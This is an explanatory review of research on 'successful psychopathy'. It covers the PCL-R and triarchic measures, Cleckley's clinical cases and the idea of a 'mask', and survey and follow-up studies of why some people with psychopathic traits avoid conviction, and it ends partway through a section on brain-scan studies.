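# Successful psychopaths and the concealment of callousness behind prosocial behavior

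## What psychopathy is and what counts as success

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits, present to differing degrees, that combines callousness and manipulation, often with impulsive and antisocial behavior. Callousness here means a lack of concern for other people's suffering and a lack of guilt about causing it. Psychologists have studied these traits mostly in prisons, but some people with marked psychopathic traits are never imprisoned. They hold respected jobs, and their acquaintances may think they are kind. Researchers use the term "successful psychopathy" when someone with marked psychopathic traits avoids the usual consequences (conviction, prison, failure at work) or gains status. Studies differ on which of these outcomes they count as success.

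Psychopathy has uncertain boundaries. *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) traces the concept to the French physician Philippe Pinel, who wrote of *manie sans délire* (roughly, "madness without delusion"). The modern clinical picture comes mostly from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 described patients who seemed appealing but had little feeling. *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy* (Persson and Lilienfeld, 2019) calls psychopathy a personality disorder but notes that the main text of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, does not formally recognize it. In 1974 the British psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis complained of the condition's "wavering outlines", and forty years later *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed* (Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues, 2014) concluded that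 matters had largely not improved.

### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most research on psychopathy in offenders uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's description. A trained rater conducts a semi-structured interview, reads the person's files, and then scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (possibly or partly present) or 2 (definitely present), for a total of 0 to 40. The person does not fill in a questionnaire. The publisher, MHS, allots 90 to 120 minutes to the interview, an hour to the records and 15 to 20 minutes to the rating in *HARE PCL-R®*. The records matter because several items concern lying and charm, and a person who is good at both could mislead a rater who relied on the interview alone. Psychologists call evidence from sources other than the person collateral information.

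Raters agree fairly well. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, a second rater scored about a sixth of the interviews, and the coefficient of agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

Eighteen of the items fall into two factors. Factor 1 has eight: superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, and failure to accept responsibility for one's actions. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial way of living, including impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, a need for stimulation, poor control of behavior, juvenile delinquency, and a varied criminal record. Promiscuity and a string of short marriages count toward the total but belong to neither factor.

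The usual cutoff for calling someone a psychopath is a score of 30, which excludes thoroughly callous and manipulative people who lead orderly lives. Factor 1 is worth at most 16 points, so they score about half the cutoff. Reaching 30 takes at least 14 of the 24 points available on the other items. That doesn't require a criminal record, since a person can be impulsive, irresponsible and promiscuous within the law, but it does require some disorder in the person's life.

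Many specialists still regard the Factor 1 traits as the core of psychopathy. Verschuere and te Kaat (2020), in *What Are the Core Features of Psychopathy?*, had 57 forensic mental health professionals rank the 20 items by importance. Callousness came first with an average rank of 3.2, followed by manipulation (4.0) and lack of remorse (4.4), and all eight Factor 1 items ranked above the other twelve. The professionals may have been repeating their training, although they named personal experience as their main source. Verschuere et al. (2017) also used network analysis, which maps how strongly each item is associated with the others, and found callousness to be the most central item in two samples of American offenders (1,559 and 3,954 people). In the total score, however, callousness is worth 2 points, the same as the item for short marriages. A cold manipulator who has never broken a law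 and a remorseful, impulsive man with a long record can therefore both score 16.

### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

*Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy* (Patrick, Fowles and Krueger, 2009) divides the condition differently, into three traits that researchers can measure separately. Boldness is social dominance, fearlessness and resilience under stress. Meanness is callousness, aggression and detachment from others. Disinhibition is weak impulse control. This division suits the study of success because it allows for people who are high on one trait and low on another, and because boldness looks useful in ordinary life.

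The main complaint against the model, made by some psychologists, is that a trait as useful and as close to good mental health as boldness does not belong in a disorder. Persson and Lilienfeld concede that boldness alone cannot mark anyone as a psychopath, but they argue that psychopathy without it largely resembles antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that gives heavy weight to irresponsible and law-breaking conduct. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that, for each of the three traits, some scholars doubt that it is essential. Meanness is the most relevant trait to hidden callousness, because a bold person may care a good deal about others.

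### What a questionnaire score means

The PCL-R takes hours and needs files that most people outside institutions do not have. Studies of students, employees and the general public therefore rely mainly on self-report questionnaires. Four appear often in the literature: the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP), the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM). The TriPM, which *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* describes, has 58 statements that people mark from 0 (false) to 3 (true). Nineteen measure boldness, nineteen meanness and twenty disinhibition.

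A score on such a scale has meaning mainly by comparison with other people's scores. In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, a study of how people's pupils respond to emotional material, participants averaged 12.6 out of 57 on meanness, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8.5. A score of 21 was therefore about one standard deviation above average, yet over nineteen statements it amounts to an average answer of "somewhat false". In a survey, "high in psychopathic traits" often means only higher than the other volunteers.

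Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that self-report questionnaires measure psychopathy better than psychologists had long expected, given psychopaths' reputation for lying. Scores agree well with informant reports, which are ratings by people who know the person. People with high scores also tend to get somewhat lower results on scales that detect an effort to look good, since they admit to unattractive things. Persson and Lilienfeld add that this holds as long as nothing outside the study gives people a reason to lie, which is true of an anonymous volunteer but not of a job applicant.

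All these instruments measure psychopathy by degree, and the evidence suggests that psychopathy itself varies by degree. Taxometric analyses, which test statistically whether a population splits into two distinct groups or varies along a continuum, strongly favor a continuum for psychopathy, according to Lilienfeld and colleagues. Cutoffs are therefore conventions. *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* gives 30 as the diagnostic score on the PCL-R but notes that Scandinavian studies have used 25, so a man who scores 27 counts as a psychopath in some countries' research but not in others'. Researchers who work from files without an interview also use a cutoff of about 25, because file ratings run slightly low for high scorers, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*.

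Estimates of psychopathy's base rate, meaning how common it is in the group under study, depend on the instrument and cutoff. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 percent. The estimate was 1.2 percent with the PCL-R or its shorter versions and 5.4 percent with other instruments. In the PCL-R's reference samples from North American prisons, 15.7 percent of the men and 10.3 percent of the women scored 30 or higher.

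### Reading a correlation

Much of the research on these scales reports results as a correlation coefficient (*r*), which shows how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both always rise together). Persson and Lilienfeld adopt psychologists' guidelines, which treat 0.10 as relatively small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as relatively large.

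An *r* of 0.3 is weaker than the phrase "relatively large" suggests. If both measurements follow the usual bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people who are above average on one will also be above average on the other, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other, here 9 percent. A correlation of this size can matter a great deal across thousands of people and still be a poor guide to any one of them. It also doesn't show which of the two things, if either, causes the other.

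In *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning*, boldness and meanness on the TriPM correlated at 0.29, close to the case just described. Meanness and disinhibition correlated at 0.62, which would put about 71 of the 100 above average on both. That link is about as strong in other samples, at 0.53 in the pupil study and 0.58 among the 591 Americans whom Persson and Lilienfeld surveyed online. The correlation between boldness and meanness varies more, from 0.43 in the pupil study to only 0.04 in the online survey, so whether bold people tend to be callous seems to depend on the sample.

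### Meanings of success

*A systematic review on the current conceptualisations of successful psychopathy* (Wallace, Fido and colleagues, 2022) found no unified definition. Persson and Lilienfeld collected six definitions. Each requires marked psychopathic traits and one further condition: no conviction ever, not being in prison, high social status, serial killing that goes undetected for a long time, no serious antisocial behavior, or high intelligence. They also mention what may be the most common practice, which is to use "successful" as the default label for any sample not made up of prisoners or patients. By that standard, having a job or simply living in the community is enough.

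An invented case shows how much the definition of success matters. Martin, a 45-year-old sales director, charms everyone at work and has secretly diverted his clients' money for years, feeling nothing for them. When he is 47, his firm finds out and quietly dismisses him without calling the police. At 49 he is in prison for a second fraud elsewhere. At 52 he is free, working in a warehouse, and as callous as before.

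| Meaning of "successful" | Age 45 | Age 47 | Age 49 | Age 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never convicted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Not in prison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| High in status | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undetected | Yes | No | No | No |
| No aggressive antisocial behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persson and Lilienfeld find fault with most of these standards. Conviction depends on the country, the type of crime and luck, and much crime is never discovered. It also depends on age, since a 60-year-old has had more time to be convicted than a 20-year-old with the same habits. Being out of prison is an even worse criterion, because an unsuccessful psychopath would become a successful one on the day of his release. Intelligence has little relation to psychopathy in most studies and seems unlikely to produce success by itself.

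Their own proposal treats success as a matter of degree and requires marked psychopathic traits plus high social status, little aggressive antisocial behavior, or both. This handles Martin's slide in status well. But fraud is not aggression, so a literal reading has the awkward consequence that Martin is still a successful psychopath in prison.

### Callousness, conduct and the judgment of others

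Discussions of successful psychopathy often treat whether a person is callous, whether they behave well, and whether other people misjudge them as one question, but the answers can differ. Martin at 45 is callous, behaves badly, and has colleagues who think well of him. A surgeon might be just as callous but keep every rule because her career rewards it, and be accurately known as cold. She is successful by every line of the table except "Undetected", which she misses because she deceives nobody about her character. A shy, awkward man may strike people as unfeeling when he isn't.

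A questionnaire or the PCL-R's Factor 1 items can provide evidence of callousness, while court and personnel records can provide evidence of conduct. To learn whether others misjudge how callous someone is, a researcher needs both their judgments and an independent measure of callousness. A total PCL-R score combines callousness with conduct, which reflects a long debate that *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* describes over whether criminality is a core symptom of psychopathy or a result of it.

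The word "undetected" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that nobody has discovered a person's crimes or that nobody has noticed the person's indifference to others. The surgeon has committed no crimes, so she could be undetected only in the second sense. Her disposition is what she would do across situations, including those where nobody watches or rewards good behavior. Her good conduct doesn't reveal it, because her record comes almost entirely from an operating theater full of witnesses.

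## Clinical descriptions of the mask and the question of a hidden self

Cleckley's patients behaved well in front of him, which gave him much the same difficulty that anyone would have with the surgeon. In the 1930s he worked at a Veterans Administration hospital in the southeastern United States. Some of the men there talked sensibly and pleasantly, passed every mental examination and saw nothing wrong with themselves, yet their records showed that their lives were in ruins. Between 1937 and 1939 he and nine other psychiatrists surveyed the patients and diagnosed about one in eight as having a psychopathic personality and no other mental disorder that might explain their condition. Cleckley described such people at length in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which he went on revising for 35 years.

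In Cleckley's time, psychiatrists applied the word "psychopathic" to almost anything, including addiction, mood disorders and hypochondria. Cleckley wanted to reserve it for one kind of patient, whom he called "the forgotten man of psychiatry". Some psychiatrists had already noticed a similar type. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin, for example, wrote of "swindlers", charming and persuasive people without loyalty who often committed fraud and ran up debts they never paid.

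Cleckley thought that an interview on the ward could not reveal the disorder, and that a psychiatrist had to follow these patients "out into the marketplace, the saloon, and the brothel", as well as to church, work and home. In practice, he relied on relatives and associates as well as on the patient. Hare later built this use of collateral information into the scoring of the PCL-R.

### Max and the other patients

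One of Cleckley's patients was Max, a veteran and boxer whom he found "bright as a dollar, smart as a whip". The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, an essay on Cleckley's influence, retells his story. Confined to the hospital, Max declared himself an artist of unusual talent. He chewed bread, modeled it into religious figures and graciously presented them to the staff. He then asked for leave to buy paints, a private room to use as a studio, and finally parole, and the staff granted all three. Soon after his release he got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

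In other cases, too, patients made a good impression that their later conduct contradicted. One woman's mother told Cleckley that her daughter meant to stop doing terrible things but "doesn't mean it enough to matter". Some patients told vivid, plausible and wholly false stories and, when caught in a lie, calmly passed it off as a joke. One man caused so much trouble on the wards that the hospital handed him over to the police, who eventually tired of him and tried to send him back.

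Cleckley described nine patients in the first edition of *The Mask of Sanity*, all men, and 15 in later editions, including women. All of them broke the law repeatedly, by theft, forgery, fraud, drunken disorder and the like, but only a few were markedly hostile or violent. It struck him that they took great risks for "astonishingly small stakes", and often for no apparent goal.

### The sixteen criteria

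From these cases Cleckley drew up 16 criteria, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The mask | Charm and good intelligence; no delusions or irrational thinking; no nervousness; suicide rarely carried out |
| Shallowness and deceit | Untruthfulness; no remorse or shame; self-centeredness and incapacity for love; little strong emotion; loss of insight; unresponsiveness in personal relations |
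| Misconduct | Antisocial acts without adequate motive; poor judgment and failure to learn from experience; unreliability; wild behavior with drink and sometimes without; an impersonal sex life; no life plan |

Hare's checklist kept many of Cleckley's criteria, but it added grandiosity, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency, and no longer listed lack of nervousness or lack of irrational thinking. Charm is the only one of the four mask criteria that remains in the PCL-R.

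Cleckley's list does not include cruelty, and Crego and Widiger (2016), in *Cleckley's psychopaths*, confirmed that his patients mostly lacked it too. They obtained the first systematic ratings of the 15 cases, on Cleckley's own criteria and 33 further traits. The patients were rated as bold, charming, dishonest, exploitative and remorseless, but not as particularly cruel, callous or physically aggressive. The picture of the psychopath as cold and predatory owes more to writers who studied criminals, such as William and Joan McCord, who in 1964 made "lovelessness" and "guiltlessness" central. Cleckley thought the mask mainly hid an inability to manage a life. It also hid indifference to other people, since his patients felt no remorse, but he did not think they were out to do harm.

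### The respectable cases

Cleckley also described six people who were not patients, including a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist. He called these cases "incomplete manifestations or suggestions of the disorder". He thought the same process was at work in them, but they still functioned successfully at work and socially. In his view, such people could have more in common with his patients than someone who had only gone through a period of delinquency. He defined the disorder by a lack of inner response, which usually led to a ruined life.

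These six cases are the closest in the book to what psychologists now call successful psychopaths, and the evidence for them is the weakest. Cleckley could compare the hospital patients' pleasant interviews with their records of disaster, but he had to infer a physician's inner lack from much less evidence when the physician still had a practice.

Later readers have emphasized psychopaths' success more than Cleckley did. Farnam Street's blog post *The Mask of Sanity*, named after his book, quotes his line that the psychopath "not infrequently succeeds in business or professional activities", then discusses how psychopaths manipulate people. But most of the people Cleckley described in detail could not have manipulated anyone for long, because they kept wrecking their own schemes.

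### Words without their meaning

Cleckley argued that these patients could use the language of feeling without having the experience that gives it meaning. He compared them to someone born completely color-blind, who learns to call grass green and blood red and can talk about sunsets, but has never seen those colors. In the same way, a psychopath learns when people say "I'm sorry" or "I love you" and says it at the right moment, with the right expression. Cleckley wrote that such a man "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", and has no way of realizing that he does not.

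Cleckley called this a "semantic" disorder. He took the term from the neurologist Henry Head, who had used it for a form of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, in which speech stays fairly intact but the grasp of meaning fails. Some readers therefore thought Cleckley was proposing a fault in language, which he denied. He meant that the emotional basis of ordinary purposes and loyalties was missing. Without it, he argued, a person could not learn from experience as others do, because neither success nor disgrace would matter enough to change what he did.

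Cleckley admitted that he had no proof. He suspected a subtle biological defect, probably inborn, but called that idea speculative too. In the preface to a revised edition of *The mask of sanity*, he wrote that the patients' abilities were "excellent at the only levels where we can formally test them", so his hypothesis placed the defect where he had no test for it. A doctor can test for color blindness with a plate of colored dots, but Cleckley had only the patients' conduct, and a person who understood feelings but didn't care could have behaved the same way. Experiments in which offenders are instructed to empathize bear on the question more directly.

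### A self that knows it is acting

In the popular idea of the mask, which is simpler than Cleckley's, a callous person knows that he is callous and that others would dislike it, and he feigns warmth to get what he wants.

Hare's clinical writing offers the best support for this. In *Without Conscience* (1993), he described psychopaths as "social predators" who charm and manipulate others and leave them hurt and poorer. They are charming when it benefits them, which is hard to explain unless they have some idea of what others want to see. Max fits this description well up to his release. He first gave presents, then made a series of requests, each making the next seem reasonable. Kraepelin's swindlers also fit, because a fraud usually has to keep track of what the victim believes.

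First-person accounts also describe this concealment. A woman who uses the pseudonym M.E. Thomas began a blog about her life in 2008 and later turned it into *Confessions of a Sociopath: A Life Spent Hiding in Plain Sight*. Her pseudonym and subtitle show that she knows she has something to hide. In a talk quoted by The New Republic, she gave a reason for hiding: "If you're a psychopath you're persecuted, not accommodated."

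This evidence has weaknesses. Hare warned that many of his examples came from news reports and other people's accounts, and that the individuals "may or may not be psychopaths". His own subjects were largely prisoners, whose deceptions had been discovered, and fraud victims tend to see past kindnesses as planned. Thomas's reason for hiding would apply to anyone with a stigmatized condition, and a person can conceal an unpopular trait without having any further scheme.

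### A fluent surface with no plan behind it

Cleckley thought that there was usually no second self behind the performance, partly because of his patients' manner. *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* (Manson, Gervais and Bryant, 2018) quotes his remark that the typical psychopath makes an unusually good first impression and does not seem to be "artificially exerting himself like one who is covering up". Cleckley also described him as friendly and easy to talk to.

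This is weak evidence on its own, since a good actor also looks relaxed. Practice also matters, because a child who learns to say the expected thing may do it deliberately at first and without thinking by adulthood.

The patients' conduct is stronger evidence against a hidden schemer. A schemer who had won parole would be expected to enjoy it, but Cleckley's patient Max threw his away almost at once. Cleckley's patients repeatedly and openly ruined activities in which they were succeeding, including crime. They also showed little interest in themselves. Cleckley recalled that his book brought him calls and letters from across North America, nearly all from desperate relatives and almost none from psychopaths. If Cleckley was right, a patient who promised to reform meant it as far as he was able to mean anything.

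The journalist Janet Malcolm objected to the idea of a simulacrum of a person behind the mask, in a passage quoted in Robin (2021), *Janet Malcolm on the moral evasion of psychological language*. She argued that calling a wrongdoer defective is a way to avoid the thought that an ordinary human being did wrong. Her objection is moral and doesn't refute Cleckley, because a defect could exist even if people found it convenient to believe in. But it does expose a gap in his reasoning, since he inferred the missing feelings mostly from the bad conduct and then used them to explain that conduct.

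### The trait view

On a third account, there is no mask. People vary in boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and a person high in all three is relaxed and likable, cares little about others, and acts on impulse. Both his friendliness and his indifference are real. His relaxed manner comes from boldness, and listeners mistake it for concern because they assume that a pleasant person cares about them. Most conversations never test that assumption, since he can ask about a colleague's sick child without having to prove that he cares.

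One argument for this account is that poise and misconduct seem to have largely separate sources. The psychologist Daniel Blonigen and his colleagues studied twins who had completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Genetic differences accounted for 46 percent of the variation in fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and 51 percent of the variation in impulsive antisociality, which is close to disinhibition. The researchers also estimated how much the genetic influences on each trait overlapped with those on a group of disorders marked by rule-breaking and poor impulse control. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the estimate was 0.49 for impulsive antisociality but only 0.16 for fearless dominance. If one emotional defect produced both poise and misconduct, the estimate for fearless dominance should be much higher. Cleckley could have answered that fearlessness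 is narrower than the general poverty of feeling he had in mind, which nobody has found a good way to measure.

Another argument is that many callous people will admit to being callous. People who score high on anonymous questionnaires have agreed with unflattering statements about themselves. In *Without Conscience*, an offender asked whether he felt bad about hurting people said that he sometimes did, but compared it to squashing a bug. In her memoir *Sociopath*, Patric Gagne describes stealing trinkets as a child and confessing every theft to her mother, who nicknamed her "honest girl". Gagne felt no shame, so she had no reason to hide the thefts. According to The New Republic, she went on to break into neighbors' houses repeatedly, take cars for joyrides and stalk people.

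The trait view explains Martin, the sales director, less well, because he diverted his clients' money for years and had to lie to do it. A defender of the trait view can fairly reply that any thief conceals his crime, and that this doesn't show Martin was also faking his personality. But the reply doesn't explain his manner with the clients. He may have liked their company and robbed them anyway, or he may have studied how to seem fond of them.

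### Criticism of the diagnosis

Some critics doubt that the category is worth keeping. In *The Great American Disorder*, a reassessment of Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity*, Heilskov (2026) remarks that the concept has persisted although the official manuals dropped it almost half a century ago. He traces the public's familiarity with psychopaths to Cleckley's criteria. Hare himself has written that Cleckley's book contains almost no empirical data and is rich enough to support many interpretations.

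The New Republic focuses more on how people have used the label. Cleckley regarded psychopathy as a disability and wanted it treated. Later authors used the term for a kind of monster, and parole boards have used scores on Hare's checklist to keep people in prison. Gagne complains that the label brought her stigma and no options for treatment. Cleckley's moral opinions also influenced his account. He counted a "trivial" sex life as a symptom, and he called a novelist's suggestion that society might need psychopaths "perverse and degenerate".

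These criticisms weaken the first two accounts of the mask more than the trait view, because those accounts assume a distinct kind of person with an unusual inner arrangement. One can reject that assumption and still hold that people differ in how much they care about others, and that some care very little. The criticisms show that the word "psychopath" suggests a sharper boundary than the evidence supports, not that callousness is rare or harmless.

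### How the three accounts could be told apart

The accounts lead to different expectations about what a callous person with good manners will do.

| Account | Slips | Conduct when unobserved | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self that is acting | Contempt or a contradictory story when tired, drunk or surprised, then a quick repair | Changes sharply, depending on the chance of being caught | Accurate, though he may lie about it |
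| A fluent surface | Warm words next to acts that contradict them, with no embarrassment | Goes wrong whether or not anyone is watching | Poor, since he thinks he feels what others feel |
| Traits, with nothing hidden | Few, but indifference shows when concern would cost him something | Depends on his other motives, such as ambition and habit | Ordinary, and he may admit to caring little if honesty is free |

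In their conduct, Cleckley's patients fit the second row best, because they misbehaved in front of the people whose good opinion they needed, which a competent schemer would avoid. They also fit the third row if they were very high in disinhibition. The surgeon is harder to place because all three accounts are consistent with her behaving perfectly at work for an entire career. The accounts differ only on what she would do if a mistake of hers could never be discovered.

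Self-knowledge looks like the best way to distinguish Cleckley's account from the others, because he made the strong claim that psychopaths could not know they don't care about others' feelings. People who agree with that description of themselves in a questionnaire seem to know it. But they may still not understand what they lack, just as a color-blind man can learn that he is color-blind without ever learning what red looks like. Thomas and Gagne, for example, may have worked out from other people's reactions that they lack something. Cleckley would then be wrong about insight and possibly right about the deficit.

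A person can fit more than one row. Someone might lie carefully about his crimes, apologize fluently with little idea of what remorse feels like, and cheerfully admit to anyone who asks that he doesn't care about strangers.

### What case description cannot settle

The descriptions by Cleckley, Hare and the memoirists are all based on selected groups. A man who schemed well enough to stay out of trouble would not have reached Cleckley's ward, so the aimlessness of the patients there may reflect who ends up in a locked hospital more than it reflects psychopathy. Prisons hold people who were caught, and publishers choose people who want to tell their story and can tell it well. These groups probably include few callous people who kept every rule and whose friends thought them kind.

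The evidence also depends on one person's judgment. Cleckley chose the patients, wrote their histories in the style of a novelist, derived the criteria from those cases and used the same cases to illustrate them. Readers have no independent record to check his accounts against. His other famous case also gives reason for caution. He and his colleague Corbett Thigpen wrote *The Three Faces of Eve* (1957), about a woman with several personalities, which has sold over three million copies according to *The Three Faces of Eve and Dissociative Identity Disorder*. Critics have since questioned whether hypnosis and suggestion helped to create some of those personalities. The book ended with a cure, but the patient, Chris Costner Sizemore, later said that the personalities had stayed with her for years.

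Clinicians who agree that someone is a psychopath can still disagree about that person's mind. In 1979 Cleckley examined the serial killer Ted Bundy before his trial in Florida, and both he and a psychiatrist for the defense concluded that Bundy was a psychopath. Cleckley told the court that Bundy was competent to stand trial, but the defense psychiatrist disagreed.

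## Surveys and follow-up studies of why some people with psychopathic traits do well

Psychologists in hospitals and courts mostly meet people whose lives have gone wrong. To learn why others with similar traits stay out of trouble, researchers have surveyed members of the public about their traits, jobs and crimes, and have followed young offenders for years. Their explanations fall into four models. Wallace, Fido and colleagues (2025) describe three of them in *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale*: differential severity, moderated expression and differential configuration. Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019) tested the fourth, which they call the compensatory model, in *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*.

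### Four models

The models are easiest to compare as equations. Let H be the harm a person does, P the strength of their psychopathic traits, and M a protective factor such as intelligence, self-control or income. The units are arbitrary, and b and c are constants.

The simplest explanation is differential severity, in which harm rises in proportion to psychopathic traits (H = bP). On this account, people who do well merely have milder traits than people in prison.

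The moderated expression model adds a protective factor, M, to the effect of psychopathic traits, P, so that harm is H = bP − cPM. Each point of M reduces the harm that the traits cause. M is independent of P, so a callous person is as likely as anyone else to be clever or well off. Suppose b = 1 and c = 0.2. For a person with P = 4 and no protection (M = 0), harm is 4. For a person with the same traits and M = 4, it is 4 − 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 0.8, a fifth as much. With these values, an M above 5 would make harm negative, so the equation only works over a limited range.

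The compensatory model keeps this equation but lets M grow. People high in P develop stronger self-control over the years, which holds back their antisocial impulses. One way to write this is M = gPt, where t is the number of years and g is the rate of growth. If g = 0.1, a person with P = 4 goes from M = 0 to M = 4 in ten years, and the harm they do falls from 4 to 0.8. Someone with P = 1 reaches M = 1 in the same time and also does harm of 0.8. By then, no one could tell from their behavior alone which of the two had four times the psychopathic traits. The rate g must differ from person to person, because otherwise everyone high in P would turn out well.

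The differential configuration model replaces the single psychopathy score P with separate traits. Suppose harm equals half the meanness score plus the disinhibition score, and boldness adds nothing. Someone who scores 4 on boldness, 3 on meanness and 1 on disinhibition would have a harm score of 2.5. Someone who scores 1, 3 and 4 would have a harm score of 5.5, even though the two people have the same total and the same meanness score.

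| Model | Why a person does little harm | Is the person still callous? |
|---|---|---|
| Differential severity | Milder traits | Less than people who do more harm |
| Moderated expression | Protection that has nothing to do with the traits | Yes |
| Compensatory | Self-control that grew with age | Yes |
| Differential configuration | A mix with little disinhibition | Depends on how much meanness is in the mix |

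### Milder traits

On average, people with stronger psychopathic traits do more harm. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* compared people outside prison who had high psychopathy scores with a control group. On a questionnaire about antisocial behavior, the high scorers averaged 95 and the controls 59, a gap of about two standard deviations. The high scorers' odds of having committed at least one crime (the chance that someone had, divided by the chance that they hadn't) were 13 times as high as the controls', their odds of a charge 3.9 times as high, and their odds of a conviction 3.1 times as high.

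Most of the drop from 13 to 3.1 could occur even if psychopathic people were no better than others at escaping the law. Suppose 20 percent of controls and 76 percent of high scorers had committed a crime, which gives an odds ratio of about 13. If the police charged 30 percent of the offenders in each group, 6 percent of controls and 23 percent of high scorers would have a charge, and the odds ratio would fall to about 4.7.

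The spread in self-reported antisocial behavior is a problem for the severity model. At least one person who scored high on psychopathic traits had an antisocial behavior score of only 44, well below the control average. If the behavior scores follow a bell curve, about 1 high scorer in 40 reported less antisocial behavior than the average control. They are the obvious candidates for successful psychopathy, though some may have had milder traits than their scores implied, and others may have underreported their behavior.

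*Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* distinguished adolescents whose callousness stayed high over time from those who also had lasting conduct problems. The adolescents who were only callous scored low on anxiety and on reactive aggression, which is aggression in response to provocation. The paper suggests that better emotional control may have kept them out of trouble. It is equally possible that they rarely got angry and so needed little control.

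### Protective factors

In *Evaluation of the Moderated-Expression and Differential Configuration Hypotheses*, Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested whether poor emotional processing, weak mental control, drug and alcohol misuse, income or education changed how strongly boldness, meanness and disinhibition were each associated with criminality. They recruited 212 people from the community, deliberately including many with psychopathic traits, and combined several questionnaires to estimate each person's level of the three traits.

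Meanness was more strongly associated with crime in people who misused drugs or alcohol, processed emotion poorly, or were high in disinhibition. The disinhibition result supports differential configuration, because one psychopathic trait changed the effect of another. It also fits the surgeon who keeps every rule, since mean people with good impulse control were less likely to break the law. Such people are a minority, because meanness and disinhibition tend to occur together.

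The findings for boldness are harder to interpret. Personal income weakened its link with crime, as moderated expression predicts. But the link was also weaker in people who made more errors on a go/no-go task, in which they must press a button for some signals and hold back for others. Pressing at the wrong time is normally a sign of poor control, which should not protect anyone from a criminal record. The study tested several moderators against three traits in only 212 people, so one or two of the results may be due to chance. It also collected data at only one point in time and defined success as not being criminal, which leaves out careers, friendships and other things people usually mean by doing well.

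Veltman (2024), in *Elucidating Successful Manifestations of Psychopathy*, raised the same complaint about the field and used a broader standard of success. Her doctoral thesis drew on two large longitudinal datasets, and three of its four studies measured success by crime, wealth, health and relationships. She found support for both moderated expression and differential configuration. Environmental factors, cognitive factors and the mix of traits helped distinguish successful from unsuccessful psychopathic people.

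Lasko and colleagues also cite a study of people recruited through temporary employment agencies. Those with psychopathic traits and no arrests or convictions did better on tests of planning and mental control than people with few psychopathic traits. Based on laboratory experiments, researchers have also proposed that stronger bodily responses to stress protect unconvicted offenders.

### Self-control that grows

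The idea that self-control helps some psychopaths succeed came partly from a 2010 survey of American attorneys, clinical psychology professors and specialists in psychology and law. *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* (Young, 2020) describes the results. Respondents who had known someone who matched Hare's definition of a psychopath but was successful in life rated that person's personality. The successful psychopaths scored as more conscientious than typical ones, meaning more self-disciplined and more driven to achieve. This is a weak test, because the respondents chose the cases, and people trying to recall someone successful will tend to think of someone disciplined.

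Emily Lasko and David Chester of Virginia Commonwealth University looked for the same difference in offenders. They used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had each committed a serious offense, such as sexual assault or a weapons crime. Every six months the adolescents filled in questionnaires on their psychopathic traits, impulse control, ability to suppress aggression, and any new offenses. Lasko and Chester classed those who did not reoffend as successful and the rest as unsuccessful.

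Adolescents who began with high scores on grandiose and manipulative traits later showed steeper increases in impulse control and suppression of aggression. This effect was notably larger in the successful group. The pattern held when Lasko and Chester changed the number of new offenses that separated the two groups, and when they defined success as being enrolled in school.

This is the best evidence for the compensatory model, because it follows the same people and measures their self-control as it changes. But self-control can increase steeply and still be low. An adolescent whose self-control rises from 1.5 to 3 on a five-point scale has gained three times as much as one who rises from 3.5 to 4, but still has less. PsyPost (2021) quotes the suggestion that successful psychopathic people may develop self-control faster than their more prosocial peers but still fall short of them. People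 who start low also have more room to improve, so if the grandiose adolescents started low, some of their gain would have occurred even without compensation.

The adolescents reported on themselves, which is a bigger problem here than in most surveys. Grandiose teenagers may exaggerate how well they have learned to control themselves, and manipulative ones may leave out recent crimes. A teenager who did both would look like a successful psychopath. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Self-control may prevent new offenses, but staying out of trouble may also give a young person a more settled life in which self-control develops.

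Avoiding new offenses is also a weak measure of success. An adolescent who stopped committing crimes would count as successful whether he still lied to his family and used his friends or had come to care about other people. The compensatory model describes the first case, in which his traits stay much the same while his behavior improves. School enrollment doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

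### Brain scans at one moment

Lasko and colleagues had earlier looked for signs of compensation in the brain. They measured gray matter density in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobes that helps people restrain impulses and regulate emotion. They reasoned that if successful psychopathic people compensate, those with stronger psychopathic traits should have denser gray matter there.

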